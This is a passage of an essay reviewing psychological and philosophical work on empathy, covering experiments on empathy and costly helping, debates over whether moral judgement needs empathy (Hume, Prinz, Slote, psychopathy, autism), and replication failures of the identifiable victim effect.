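### People who feel others' pain on their own bodies

If affective sharing increases helping, people who report bodily pain when they see someone else hurt should help more than others. In *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes*, Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared 13 women who reported such experiences with 18 who did not. In each of 60 trials, a participant watched a video of a woman receiving a shock or a slap on the hand with a belt. The participant then received six euros and could give up some of this money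 to make the next shock or slap milder. At the end, she took home a tenth of what she had kept.

Women who reported feeling others' pain gave up 3.32 euros per trial, compared with 1.94 for the other women. Over the whole task, this cost them about 20 euros of a possible 36, compared with about 12 for the other women. Their donations also rose more steeply with the pain of the woman in the video.

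The difference is large but hard to interpret because of how the researchers formed the groups. They waited until the end of the experiment to ask participants whether they felt others' pain, and a woman who had just given away most of her money might have been readier to say yes. When the researchers grouped people by a detailed questionnaire instead, the difference was weaker. Seven participants had come from an earlier study, in which people with similar experiences had given more money to strangers, so the new result is not fully independent of the old one.

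Bodily sharing may not be the reason for the generosity either. Ioumpa and colleagues expected the difference to be greatest when the video showed only a slapped hand, which an observer can easily map onto her own, but it was just as large when the woman's face showed her pain. The two groups did not differ reliably on a standard empathy questionnaire, and none of its scales, including empathic concern, predicted donations. People's general ratings of their own empathy may not closely reflect what they feel about a particular person in pain.

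### When empathy does not predict giving

In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. In *Do Empathic Individuals Behave More Prosocially?*, Schaefer, Kühnel and colleagues (2021) found that people who described themselves as more concerned for others made fewer generous choices in this game (r = −0.40, 38 people). Self-described concern was not significantly related to the amount of money they gave.

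The choices in this experiment were very different from helping someone in pain. In a typical one, participants could keep €7.80 and give €7.20, or keep €7.20 and give €7.80. The recipient was a stranger with no apparent need, and even the "selfish" option gave that person almost half the money. Someone who feels strongly for people in trouble has no special reason to prefer the more generous option.

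Experiments that try to increase empathy before a dictator game have had mixed results. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports that a perspective-taking exercise did not change how much people gave. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, participants gave away more than 70 percent of their money after an exercise that showed them the recipient suffering, and the increase in giving was associated with stronger empathic feelings. The visible suffering is a likely reason for the difference, because Batson's hypothesis predicts that empathy increases help for someone in need, not generosity in general.

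### Reducing empathy with a placebo painkiller

Researchers at the University of Vienna, including Markus Rütgen, Helena Hartmann and Claus Lamm, have tried to reduce empathy for pain by making people less sensitive to their own pain. They give participants an inert pill and convince them it is a strong painkiller. In several experiments, people who took it reported less pain from shocks and less empathy for another person receiving them. If empathy affects helping, the pill should also make people help less.

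Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, a preregistered experiment with 45 people who took the pill and 45 who did not. In each of 75 trials, another person, really an actor, was due to receive six very painful shocks. The participant could rest, or could squeeze a handle at 30 to 70 percent of full strength to spare the actor one to five of the shocks.

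The pill did not significantly reduce how often people helped overall. It reduced helping only when squeezing would spare the actor a single shock. Participants who took it also squeezed slightly less hard (0.43 versus 0.44 on the researchers' measure, p = 0.022). Hartmann and colleagues suggest that almost everyone feels obliged to help when it would prevent a lot of pain, and that a weaker empathic response matters only when the benefit is small. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

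The larger problem is that the pill did not significantly reduce empathy. It lowered participants' ratings of their own pain, but their ratings of the actor's pain, and of how unpleasant it was to watch, fell by at most 0.15 standard deviations. The correlation between unpleasantness and helping was 0.22. Even if that correlation is entirely causal, the expected fall in helping is only 0.15 × 0.22, or about 0.03 standard deviations. An experiment with 45 people in each group could not detect such a small effect, so if the pill did reduce helping, it probably did not do so by reducing empathy.

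Earlier experiments reduced empathy by 0.44 to 0.76 standard deviations. By the same calculation, a reduction of 0.6 should lower helping by 0.13 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A normal laboratory experiment may therefore be too small to detect a change in helping, even if it succeeds in reducing empathy.

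Hartmann and colleagues still argue that lower empathy led people to help less. In an exploratory mediation analysis, people who reported less pain from their own shocks found the actor's pain less unpleasant, and people who found it less unpleasant helped less. But the overall relation between reduced pain and helping was not significant in this analysis (p = 0.18). Participants also rated their own pain only after the helping task, and some may give low ratings to everything.

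The groups also differed in other ways. People in the placebo group met a supposed doctor and received extra shocks to convince them that the pill worked, while the others waited. The researchers also replaced people who did not respond to the placebo, which could have made the placebo group more suggestible.

It is also uncertain what a placebo does to empathy. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) acknowledge in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* that the mechanism is still unclear. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) report in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* that applying a fake painkilling gel to one part of the body, instead of giving a pill, did not reduce empathy in the way they had predicted.

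### Disturbing the somatosensory cortex

Gallo, Paracampo and colleagues (2018), in *The causal role of the somatosensory cortex in prosocial behaviour*, intervened in the brain directly. They devised the donation task that Ioumpa and colleagues later used. In one experiment, 15 participants did the task both with sham stimulation and with magnetic pulses that disturbed the part of the left somatosensory cortex that represents the hand.

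The pulses did not change the average donation, but they weakened the relation between donations and pain when the video showed only the slapped hand. The slope relating donations to the pain in the video was 0.54 on a standardised scale with sham stimulation and 0.45 with real stimulation. When participants could see the woman's face, the slope hardly changed (0.55 and 0.56).

A further experiment suggests why. Twenty-five other people rated the pain in the videos while a weak electric current passed through the same area. The current, which the researchers expected to make the hand region more active, brought ratings of the slapped hand closer to those of an independent group (p = 0.04). Gallo and colleagues conclude that this region helps observers judge pain from the way a hand moves.

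If so, the magnetic pulses made people worse at judging who needed help without making them care less. They gave the same total amount but matched it less closely to the pain. De Ruddere and colleagues found a similar loss of sensitivity when observers rated patients they disliked, which could lead people to give too little help for severe pain even if they were willing to help. However, both main results in Gallo and colleagues' study only just reach significance, and the magnetic stimulation experiment was very small. The study is still good evidence that judgements of pain can affect helping, but it does not test whether concern does.

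### Obeying an order to hurt someone

In *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain* (2020), the person who might feel empathy also caused the pain. Lennon (2020) explains in *Obeying Orders Reduces Empathy-Related Brain Activity* that the researchers put 40 people in pairs of an "agent" and a "victim". Over 60 rounds, the agent could press one button to give the victim a mildly painful shock and earn five cents, or another that did nothing. In some rounds the agent chose freely, and in others the experimenter gave an order.

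Agents rated the shocks as less painful when they were following orders than when they could choose, although they knew the shocks were equally strong. Their insula and anterior cingulate cortex also responded less. They felt less responsible, and a brain pattern associated with guilt was weaker. According to a University of Amsterdam account, agents also gave more shocks under orders, and the reduced response may partly explain why people commit immoral acts under coercion.

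The experiment supports the first half of that explanation better than the second. Orders did reduce the response to the victim's pain, but the researchers measured this response after the agent had pressed the button. Agents may have given more shocks simply because the experimenter told them to, and then felt less because they did not think the shocks were their fault. In the free rounds, agents had chosen to hurt someone for five cents, so part of the difference may be guilt in those rounds instead of a loss of empathy under orders.

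It is unclear whether responsibility matters in the same way when people give orders themselves. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, 23 people in a scanner either commanded someone to give shocks or passed on another person's command. Their brain responses to the shocks did not differ reliably between the two roles, but an experiment of that size could detect only very large differences.

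### Avoiding empathy to avoid helping

An unwillingness to help may reduce empathy. A man who doesn't want to drive his neighbour to hospital, for example, may keep himself from feeling sorry for her. The psychologists Jamil Zaki and Daryl Cameron have argued that people often choose whether to empathise based on what they expect to gain or lose. *Empathy at the Gates*, a review of empathy in moral decisions, describes this view and cites research by Shaw and colleagues in which people avoided empathy when helping would be too great a burden.

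Cameron and colleagues study a different drawback of empathising, the mental effort it takes. In their empathy selection task, participants repeatedly choose between two decks of pictures of people. With the first deck, they have to try to feel what the person feels, while with the second they only describe the person. People often avoid the first deck. In *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025) set out to replicate and extend this work by comparing empathy for one person with empathy for several.

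Effort does not seem to explain the choices well. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, a comparison group of 24 healthy people rated the feeling deck as more effortful than the describing deck (3.23 versus 2.35), but those who found it more effortful did not avoid it more (r = −0.09). *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* also found no significant relation between choosing to empathise and rating it as effortful or unpleasant. These samples are too small to rule out a moderate relation. More importantly, choosing a deck does not commit anyone to help, so the results are weak evidence about whether people avoid empathy to save themselves money, time or pain.

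Motivated avoidance could produce a correlation between empathy and helping even if empathy had no effect on helping. This is less likely in Hein and colleagues' experiment because they measured skin conductance before the women made their choices, at least if the women did not yet know that they would be able to take the shocks. Batson's experiments are better protected because the experimenters randomly assigned who would imagine Janet's feelings. Influence may well run in both directions, so that people help more when they feel sorry for someone and also let themselves feel more when they expect helping to be easy. The man might feel sorrier for his neighbour, for example, if she only needed him to call a taxi.

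### From context to feeling to helping

Strong evidence shows that context can change how people respond to another's pain. Fairly good evidence also shows that leading people to feel more concern makes them more willing to help someone in need, as long as helping requires only a modest sacrifice. The evidence is much weaker that a situation can reduce help by reducing concern for a person in pain. The first two findings do not establish this, because a context may change affective sharing or arousal without changing the concern that leads to helping.

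Context can also reduce helping without any apparent loss of empathy, as in the bystander effect. Conversely, the unmoved demonstrators in Zhou and colleagues' study changed what participants said they felt but not how much help they offered.

Some experiments find that empathy changes together with helping, or at least with restraint from harm. Football fans showed less empathy for a rival and were less willing to help, and Karos and colleagues' participants felt less compassion for a threatening actor and gave her more shocks. But team loyalty could have separately reduced the fans' empathy and their willingness to help, and resentment could have both reduced compassion and made people want revenge. To show that empathy was responsible, researchers would have to restore concern for the rival or the threatening actor without changing the loyalty or resentment, and then find that people treated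 that person better.

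## Whether moral judgement needs empathy

Judging that someone acted badly can reduce empathy for that person, as it did for the unfair player in the trust game. Many philosophers have thought that moral judgement also depends on empathy. Suppose a girl sees an older boy push her friend off a swing. She winces as her friend hits the ground, and she thinks the boy did wrong. Her empathy may have been necessary, so that she could not have made the judgement without it. Or it may be a typical cause, if shared feelings usually lead people to such judgements but other things can too. Or it may just be useful, because it helps her notice the wrong or judge it more accurately. One clear case of moral judgement without empathy would refute only the claim that empathy is necessary.

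### Hume on sympathy and approval

David Hume gave the classic argument for a close connection between moral judgement and empathy. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he calls the capacity "sympathy". The word "empathy" did not enter English until 1909, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. By sympathy Hume means something close to affective sharing. He compares people to strings wound to the same tension, so that the movement of one passes to the rest. He holds that nobody perceives another person's feeling directly, so an observer has to infer it from its causes or effects. He says that at a serious operation, seeing the bandages laid out and the irons heating would make him feel pity and terror before it began.

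His argument has four steps:

1. To approve of a character trait is to feel a certain kind of pleasure when considering it.
2. People approve of traits such as justice because these traits tend to benefit society.
3. When a person's own interests and friends are not involved, the good of society can please that person only through sympathy.
4. So approval of these traits comes from sympathy.

Hume himself raises the objection that people sympathise more with their compatriots than with foreigners, yet approve equally of the same qualities in England and in China. He replies that people learn to judge from "steady and general points of view", setting aside their own position and considering how a trait affects those who deal with the person who has it. An employer may feel more affection for a hard-working servant than for Marcus Brutus, but he doesn't conclude that the servant is more praiseworthy.

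This reply makes moral judgement less dependent on felt sympathy. Hume admits that feelings often resist correction, and that people then correct only what they say. Someone can therefore condemn a crime in ancient Greece while feeling very little, because she knows how much sympathy she would feel if it happened next door. Hume's theory can allow for judgements like hers, but it then gives little support to the idea that every moral judgement requires a shared feeling.

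### Judging without sharing a feeling

The philosopher Jesse Prinz agrees with Hume that moral judgements consist of feelings, but denies that they depend on empathy, by which he means feeling what one takes another person to be feeling. In *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?*, Prinz (2011) asks whether people need empathy to make moral judgements, to develop the ability to make them, or to act on them. He leaves open whether morality requires concern for others.

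His argument about judgement is short:

1. If moral judgement required empathy, nobody could judge an act wrong without sharing the feelings of someone involved.
2. People do judge acts wrong without sharing such feelings.
3. So moral judgement does not require empathy.

The argument is valid, and the second premise rests on a series of examples that vary in strength. In one, a surgeon could kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. Prinz suggests that people feel more empathy in total for the five, yet judge the killing wrong. This shows that the total amount of empathy does not determine the verdict, but someone who condemns the killing may still share the victim's terror. Kauppinen (2016), in *Empathy and Moral Judgment*, points out that in the view of Adam Smith, who built on Hume's theory, even an impartial observer might share the resentment of one person sacrificed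 for many.

Cases in which the person judging is also the victim are stronger. A woman whose bicycle has been stolen thinks the thief wronged her, and it makes little sense to say that she empathises with herself. A defender of empathy could reply that her anger becomes moral only when she considers how theft affects other people. Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, answers that she can generalise without imagining other victims, just by classifying the act as stealing and thinking that stealing is wrong.

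Other wrongs have no identifiable victim. Tax evasion harms the public, but few people who condemn it picture anyone suffering. People also condemn acts that seem to harm nobody, such as consensual sex between adult siblings or damage to the grave of someone with no surviving relatives. Someone could object that people feel only disgust in these cases and make no moral judgement, but this objection is circular if its only basis is that empathy is missing.

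These examples refute the claim that every moral judgement needs empathy, though Kauppinen says few if any people defend it. Prinz proposes instead that people connect emotions directly with types of act, so recognising something as theft is enough to make them angry. This account of everyday judgement is simpler, but it does not explain how the connections arise.

Some critics think Prinz's argument succeeds only because he defines empathy too narrowly. Isern-Mas and Gomila (2019), in *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?*, object that he requires the observer's feeling to match the sufferer's. A mother who sees her son humiliated may feel tender and protective instead of humiliated, and some philosophers would call this empathy because her feeling suits his situation. They argue that Prinz's definition lets him show only that morality does not need emotional contagion, which hardly anyone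 would dispute.

This objection is unfair to Prinz, whose definition also covers feelings that people reach through imagination. A wider definition also doesn't show that people need empathy to judge tax evasion, because they may have no particular sufferer in mind for whom to have either a matching or a merely suitable feeling. The objection is stronger for moral development and motivation, because tenderness or perspective-taking could contribute to these even if matching feelings do not.

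### Slote on approval as empathy

In his book *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010), the philosopher Michael Slote goes further than Hume by claiming that approval consists of empathy. He means empathy for the person who acts, not the person affected. When a volunteer helps homeless people out of warm concern, an observer who picks up that warmth thereby approves of the volunteer. When someone treats others coldly, the observer feels a chill, which is disapproval.

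Pauer-Studer (2015), in *Moral Sentimentalism and the Normativity of Empathy*, explains why Slote focuses on empathy with the agent's motives. If moral disapproval were simply shared pain, people would have to disapprove morally of a boulder that crushed someone's foot. Slote's theory avoids this result because a boulder has no motives to empathise with. It also handles victimless wrongs better, since even these have an agent.

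One difficulty is that an observer who shares the volunteer's warmth should feel warm towards the homeless people, not towards the volunteer. Slote replies that a shared feeling is directed at whatever caused it, here the volunteer's own feeling. Kauppinen shows that this can't be right in general. If a man is angry with Eilis and his friend comes to share that anger, Slote's rule implies that the friend is angry with the man.

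The theory also seems to misdescribe the feelings involved. Prinz points out that people admire someone who helps, whereas the helper feels kindness or pity and the person helped feels gratitude. Disapproval is often anger, which is not a cold feeling. D'Arms (2011), in *Empathy, Approval, and Disapproval in Moral Sentimentalism*, likewise finds the theory implausible as a description of what approval and disapproval feel like.

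Watson, in *Comments on Michael Slote's moral sentimentalism*, also argues that people can empathise with someone and still judge the person's act wrong. Prinz's example is a recovering paedophile who empathises with another paedophile but condemns what he does. People can also disapprove of an act that has a warm motive. Kauppinen imagines an activist who feels for farm animals and so throws a cake in a politician's face.

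Pauer-Studer objects that Slote describes an observer reacting to other people's warmth or coldness, while someone deciding what to do has to ask whether her own feelings are appropriate. A doctor may feel warmly towards a frightened patient and want to hide a bad diagnosis from him. Feeling more warmth, or imagining how an observer would respond to her warmth, does not tell her whether she should. Pauer-Studer thinks Slote could add this kind of reflection to his theory, but he would then need standards other than empathy.

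### Acquiring moral concepts

A person may need a teacher to learn to read but not to read a newspaper. In the same way, an adult might condemn tax evasion without empathy but never have learned to condemn anything if she had not shared other people's feelings as a child. Prinz's argument against this possibility runs as follows:

1. Children learn to make moral judgements by associating negative emotions with certain types of act.
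2. Punishment and imitation can create these associations without empathy.
3. So children do not need empathy to learn to make moral judgements.

When a boy hits his sister, his parents may shout at him or send him to his room. He feels afraid, sad and worried about losing their love, and later he copies their outrage when he sees someone else hit a child. Prinz notes that the victim need not play any further part once the punishment begins.

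The first premise is doubtful because the boy might learn only that hitting gets him into trouble. The second premise has a problem even if he also learns to be outraged. If he feels outrage because he sees that his parents are outraged, he is empathising by Prinz's own definition, though with his parents rather than his sister.

Passos-Ferreira (2015, *In defense of empathy*) argues that children might acquire simple emotions such as fear through imitation, but not guilt or resentment. To acquire guilt or resentment, they have to understand motives and points of view that faces don't show. She limits her claim to humans and accepts that other creatures might have a morality without empathy. Prinz's account of punishment may therefore describe a possible way to learn morality, but one that is not enough for human children.

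Kauppinen adds that parental training does not explain why parents teach these rules and not others, and he describes two ways empathy could. A child who shares the hurt of several people who were cheated may come to disapprove of cheating in general. Alternatively, rules that fit people's empathic reactions may be more likely to survive from one generation to the next. In that case, a child could learn the rules without empathy, even though the community would not have had them without it.

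The ages at which children develop these abilities do not settle the question. Prinz cites evidence that children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones before age three. However, a 1979 study by Nancy Eisenberg-Berg found that empathy plays an active part in moral reasoning only at secondary school. Borg (2014) disputes this reading in *From ape empathy to human morality?*. Eisenberg-Berg read stories to 125 schoolchildren and asked what the characters should do. In one story, a poor village with barely enough food must decide whether to feed a village that has lost its crops in a flood.

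Young children may have found it hard to feel anything for such distant, imaginary people, but seven- and eight-year-olds often gave reasons such as "I'd help because he's hungry". Borg also notes that children comfort each other by the age of one. This answers Prinz's claim that empathy comes too late, but it does not show that moral judgement develops from comforting. Borg concludes only that empathy may be necessary for learning to think morally about other people's needs, even if children can learn about prohibitions without it.

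### Psychopathy

Nobody can stop children from developing empathy to see whether they still learn right from wrong, so philosophers have looked at people whose empathy seems impaired. Borg explains that a group that lacked empathy but had normal moral understanding would show that empathy is not necessary for it. A group with deficits in both would be less informative, because something else could have caused both.

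Psychopathy is a disorder that involves callousness, shallow emotions and antisocial behaviour. Psychopaths often seem good at working out what others feel but care little about it, so they appear to have trouble with affective sharing and empathic concern rather than perspective-taking. If they also fail to understand morality, this might be because understanding it requires those two parts of empathy.

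In the usual test, people are asked whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Most say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher permitted it, but that wearing the wrong clothes to school would not. In 1995, James Blair found that imprisoned psychopaths tended to call both kinds of act wrong even when permitted, and rarely mentioned harm to the victim. He concluded that they could not tell the two kinds apart and called everything wrong to make a good impression.

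However, a prisoner who wants to make a good impression might give the same answers even if he knows the difference. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues prevented this by requiring offenders to pick out eight of 16 acts as wrong regardless of what an authority says. Offenders with high overall psychopathy scores did no worse than those with low scores, though performance did vary with scores on the emotional part of the measure. Kauppinen reviewed the evidence in 2016 and judged it inconclusive. Some philosophers also doubt that the test captures what makes a rule moral.

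Even a clear deficit in psychopaths' moral understanding would have several possible explanations. Prinz attributes it to a general lack of fear and sadness, which makes punishment ineffective and weakens guilt. Others blame poor reasoning and impulse control. Passos-Ferreira accepts that psychopaths feel too little fear but argues that empathy is part of the explanation, because people who hardly feel fear cannot share it, and so may not learn why frightening others is wrong. Her account and Prinz's both predict low fear, low empathy and poor moral understanding, so finding all three in the same people does not favour either account.

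Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a moral judgement. A psychopath may say that theft is wrong but be completely unmoved by it. Some hold that a sincere moral judgement always carries some motivation, so they would say he is only repeating what others have taught him. Others would accept that he has made a moral judgement but does not care. More testing of psychopaths will not decide between these views.

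### Autism

In 2002, the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that autism provides the opposite case, moral agency without empathy, because many autistic people are conscientious despite having trouble taking other people's perspectives. Studies have also found that autistic children and adults distinguish moral from conventional rules.

Her argument depends on which part of empathy is affected. Trouble with perspective-taking does not imply a lack of affective sharing or concern, and the evidence on whether autistic people lack either is mixed. Some researchers have found that autistic people respond emotionally to others' distress. Michael Lombardo and colleagues found in 2007 that autistic people scored lower than other people on six empathy scales but high on personal distress. Prinz suggests that this distress could explain why autistic children in Blair's research reacted normally to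 disturbing photographs, because the pictures may have upset them without making them feel anything for the people shown. Autistic people also differ widely, so a group average is a poor guide to how much empathy a given person has.

If autistic people's affective sharing is largely intact, autism cannot show that morality is possible without it. Autism could still show that moral judgement does not need good perspective-taking, but some findings complicate this. In a 2011 study by Tiziana Zalla and colleagues, autistic adults distinguished moral violations from conventional ones but not from merely disgusting ones, and they rarely gave the victim's welfare as a reason. Other studies found that autistic people judged accidental harm about as severely as deliberate harm.

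The last result suggests that perspective-taking helps people judge accidents fairly. To excuse a man who has spilled hot coffee on someone, an observer has to realise that he did not mean to. An observer who misses this still makes a moral judgement, though probably an unfair one. Autistic people also judge moral violations to be wrong even when an authority allows them. This is hard to reconcile with a more radical suggestion by Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith, which Passos-Ferreira describes, that autistic people may be treating moral rules as mere conventions.

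The argument requires an example of someone who has normal fear, anger and other emotions but has never shared or imagined another person's feelings, and people with either condition don't fit that description. Isern-Mas and Gomila doubt that such a person could develop a full set of moral emotions, because feeling guilty requires some understanding of what one has done to the victim.

### Anger and guilt as motives

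People can think an act is wrong and do it anyway, so empathy might be what turns judgement into action. Prinz disagrees:

1. Moral judgements contain emotions such as anger and guilt.
2. These emotions can motivate people without empathy.
3. So moral judgements can motivate people without empathy.

*Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* (Eggers, 2022) presents Prinz's case for the first premise. Prinz argues that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgement, and that moral judgements must therefore consist of emotions. This inference is doubtful, since thunder would not consist of lightning even if each always occurred with the other. But Prinz doesn't need the inference here, because emotions that merely accompany a moral judgement can still motivate people.

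The second premise is plausible. Someone may report a shoplifter out of anger at theft, without any feeling for the shop's owners. A man with a violent temper may control it because he knows he would feel guilty if he lost it. Prinz cites a 1969 experiment by Merrill Carlsmith and Alan Gross in which people who had given shocks to an innocent person later made more than three times as many fundraising calls for a charity as people who had not. This shows that guilt can be a powerful motive, but the guilt may have come from empathy for the person they had shocked.

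A better example for Prinz is a man who feels guilty for eating the last biscuit, even though he can see that his friend is delighted he ate it. The friend is not suffering, so the man has no suffering to share. He may still have to imagine that someone else could have wanted the biscuit, which is perspective-taking, not affective sharing.

Prinz also argues that empathy is a weak motive, effective only when helping requires little sacrifice. The students who offered to take Elaine's electric shocks seem to contradict this. Prinz replies that telling people to empathise may make suffering more noticeable, which could lead them to expect more guilt if they don't help or more satisfaction if they do. If so, empathy itself may not have led the students to help. His reply is reasonable, but the students may have expected to feel guilty because they felt for Elaine. Anger and guilt can sometimes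 motivate people without empathy, but they can also depend on it.

### Moral competence beyond judgement

Isern-Mas and Gomila think Prinz's questions leave out much of morality. In their view, a morally competent person responds to other people's needs and feels bound by their legitimate demands, often before making any judgement. A man who sees a stranger struggling with a pushchair on the stairs may take one end without thinking about whether he should. Someone who had only memorised moral rules might not know what to do when no rule applied. Isern-Mas and Gomila also cite autistic people's accounts of wanting to help someone but struggling to know how.

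This is a good reason to think that moral competence includes more than correct verdicts, but a weaker reason to think it requires sharing another person's feelings, because the man on the stairs needs only to notice the problem and care about it. Isern-Mas and Gomila favour a definition of empathy that includes a helpful attitude towards others, and they also count such attitudes as part of morality. It follows almost automatically from these definitions that morality needs empathy, and Prinz could accept this without giving up his claim about shared feelings.

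They also accuse Prinz of inferring from empathy's bias and weakness that it is unnecessary. They are right that an imperfect mechanism can still be necessary, just as a person with poor eyesight still needs eyes to see. But this criticism does not affect his examples of tax evasion and of wrongs done to the person judging, because those examples do not depend on empathy's faults.

### Experiments on pain and moral judgement

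Empathy can change a moral judgement without being necessary for it. In *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments*, Xiao, Zhu and Luo (2015) tested whether people judge a theft more leniently when they have just been in pain. In their first experiment, Chinese students held one hand either in ice water for as long as they could or in warm water for 90 seconds. They then read about Heinz, who steals a drug for his dying wife because the chemist charges ten times what it costs to make. They rated how moral the theft was on a scale from 1 to 5.

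Among the 128 students in the analysis, those who had been in pain judged the theft about 0.4 standard deviations more moral (p = 0.03). They also scored higher on a questionnaire about their usual level of empathy. More empathic people may have ended up in the ice-water group by chance, so the researchers measured usual empathy beforehand in a second experiment with 120 students. The two groups had similar scores, and the effect of pain on judgement was much larger, at about one standard deviation (p < 0.001).

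The evidence that empathy caused the change is much weaker. In the second experiment, students in the pain group reported more empathy for Heinz and his wife, but empathic concern was almost unrelated to moral judgement (r = 0.06). Only perspective-taking helped explain the effect. In the published mediation analysis, each extra point of pain raised perspective-taking by 0.19 points, and each point of perspective-taking raised the moral rating by 0.07. The indirect effect is therefore:

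0.19 × 0.07 ≈ 0.013.

The direct effect of pain was 0.14, so perspective-taking accounts for less than a tenth of the total. Even that may be an overestimate, because students who had already decided that Heinz was right may have been more willing to take his perspective. Xiao and colleagues suggest that pain might also make people want to feel closer to others.

It made no significant difference whether the story described Heinz's wife as in great pain or in none, so the students' own pain did not seem to make them respond specifically to hers. Empathy also need not lead to leniency, since a student who took the chemist's perspective might have judged the theft more harshly.

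Prinz describes mock trials by Olga Tsoudis in which participants recommended harsher sentences when the victim seemed sad and lighter ones when the defendant did. Empathy for the sad person also increased. But participants could have changed their sentences without sharing anyone's feelings, if they took sadness as evidence that the victim was more badly hurt or the defendant more sorry.

Kauppinen gives a more convincing example of empathy causing a moral judgement. In September 2015, photographs of a Syrian boy who had drowned while fleeing the war led many people to conclude that Europe had a duty to help refugees. They already knew that large numbers of people were risking their lives to escape, so new information is unlikely to explain the change. The photographs may also have worked by drawing attention to the crisis, but many people said they felt sad for the boy and his family.

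Empathy can be useful even to someone who would have made a moral judgement without it. Whether Emily is to blame for hurting Joe's feelings depends partly on what she intended and whether he was hurt. Taking each person's perspective is one way to find out. Prinz accepts that noticing someone's distress can reveal a wrong that an observer would otherwise have missed. He adds that Joe could tell Emily he was hurt, and she could then regret her words without feeling any of his pain. But if Joe is too embarrassed or angry to tell her, Emily would have to work it out for herself.

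## Whether empathy is a reliable guide to moral action

A woman with £100 to give away has two leaflets. One has a photograph of a boy in her town who needs an operation on his leg. The other asks for money to buy mosquito nets for 40 children in a country she has never visited. She imagines how much the boy's leg hurts, feels sorry for him and sends him the money. Her empathy has led her to do something kind, but the nets might have prevented more suffering. Even if people can judge right and wrong without empathy, it often influences what they do, so it matters how often empathy misleads them.

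### The argument against empathy

Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom think empathy misleads people so often that they should rely on something else. Prinz made this case in his 2011 article *Against Empathy*, and Bloom expanded it in a 2016 book with the same title. By "empathy" both mean affective sharing. Their arguments have a common core:

1. Empathy is stronger for people who are near, similar to the observer or presented as single individuals than for others who need help just as much.
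2. Empathy does not grow in proportion to the number of people who need help.
3. These differences do not reflect how much each person's suffering matters.
4. A guide with these faults often leads people to act wrongly.
5. Concern for others, guided by reasoning, does better.
6. So people should rely on concern guided by reasoning instead of empathy.

Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. A Prospect review of his book recounts the case of Willie Horton, a murderer who raped a woman while on temporary release from prison in Massachusetts. The story damaged the state's governor, Michael Dukakis, in the 1988 presidential election. Evidence showed that the release programme saved lives overall by reducing reoffending. But, as with most successful prevention, nobody could identify the people it had saved, so voters could feel for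 Horton's victim but not for them.

Both critics see some value in empathy. Prinz values it in friendship, and Bloom accepts that it can make people generous. Prinz also says that empathy is a weak motive. In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) find this hard to reconcile with his other criticisms. If empathy hardly moved people, it could not lead them far astray, so Prinz's case against empathy is stronger without this claim.

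### A child on a waiting list

Batson and colleagues published the best experimental support for the fourth premise in 1995. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictitious ten-year-old with a terminal illness who was waiting for a drug that would make her more comfortable but not cure her. They could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who had waited longer or were more seriously ill. The researchers asked some participants to imagine how Sheri felt and others to listen objectively. Of those who imagined her feelings, 73 percent moved her up, compared with a minority of the others.

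In a companion experiment, participants acted as supervisors and assigned other people to tasks. Those who felt empathy for one of the workers were more likely to favour that worker, even though they agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair and less moral. This suggests that empathy and a sense of justice are separate motives that can conflict.

The experiment with Sheri supports the claim that empathy can lead people to act unfairly, but it doesn't show that concern would do better. To check that the instruction to imagine Sheri's feelings had worked, the researchers asked participants how sympathetic, warm, compassionate and tender they felt. Those words describe empathic concern, which is what Batson means by "empathy". Prinz and Bloom recommend concern instead of empathy, but in this experiment concern led people to treat other children unfairly, which is some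 evidence against their recommendation.

Bloom could reply that he recommends concern together with reasoning, and that a compassionate person who thought about the other children would leave the list alone. That is probably true, but someone who shared Sheri's feelings might also leave it alone after thinking about the other children. Participants did not hear from any child whom Sheri would displace. The favouritism might have shrunk if the researchers had asked participants to imagine how one of those children felt as well. Testing this would help show whether the way to reduce favouritism is to have less empathy or to direct it more widely.

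### One victim or eight

Bloom also relies on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to a specific person than to anonymous people with the same need. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “identified victim” effect*, compared how willing people were to contribute to one sick child and to a group of eight. Adding information such as a picture considerably increased contributions to the single child but made essentially no difference for the group. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, found that a photograph of one poor girl in Mali raised more money than figures about the number of people in need.

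Larger experiments have not confirmed the effect. A close replication of one of Kogut and Ritov's studies had 1,835 American participants, compared with 112 students in the original. Participants read that either one child or eight children would die unless someone raised $500,000 for a drug, then said how much of $5 they would give. Neither the number of children nor adding names, ages and a picture significantly affected donations, distress or empathic concern.

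Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, also failed to replicate Small and colleagues' work, a result recorded in FORRT's database entry *Sympathy and callousness*. Identifying the victim explained at most about 0.3 percent of the variation in giving, based on the upper end of the confidence interval. According to UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, the effect did not appear in field experiments either.

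A meta-analysis of 41 effects had already found an average correlation of only 0.05, which explains 0.25% of the variation. A later analysis that allowed for publication bias reduced the estimate to 0.002. According to Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, the statistical method behind such estimates can pull real effects towards zero, so the lower estimate is weak evidence on its own. But the large replications don't depend on that method, and one study with 12,802 participants found a correlation of 0.004.

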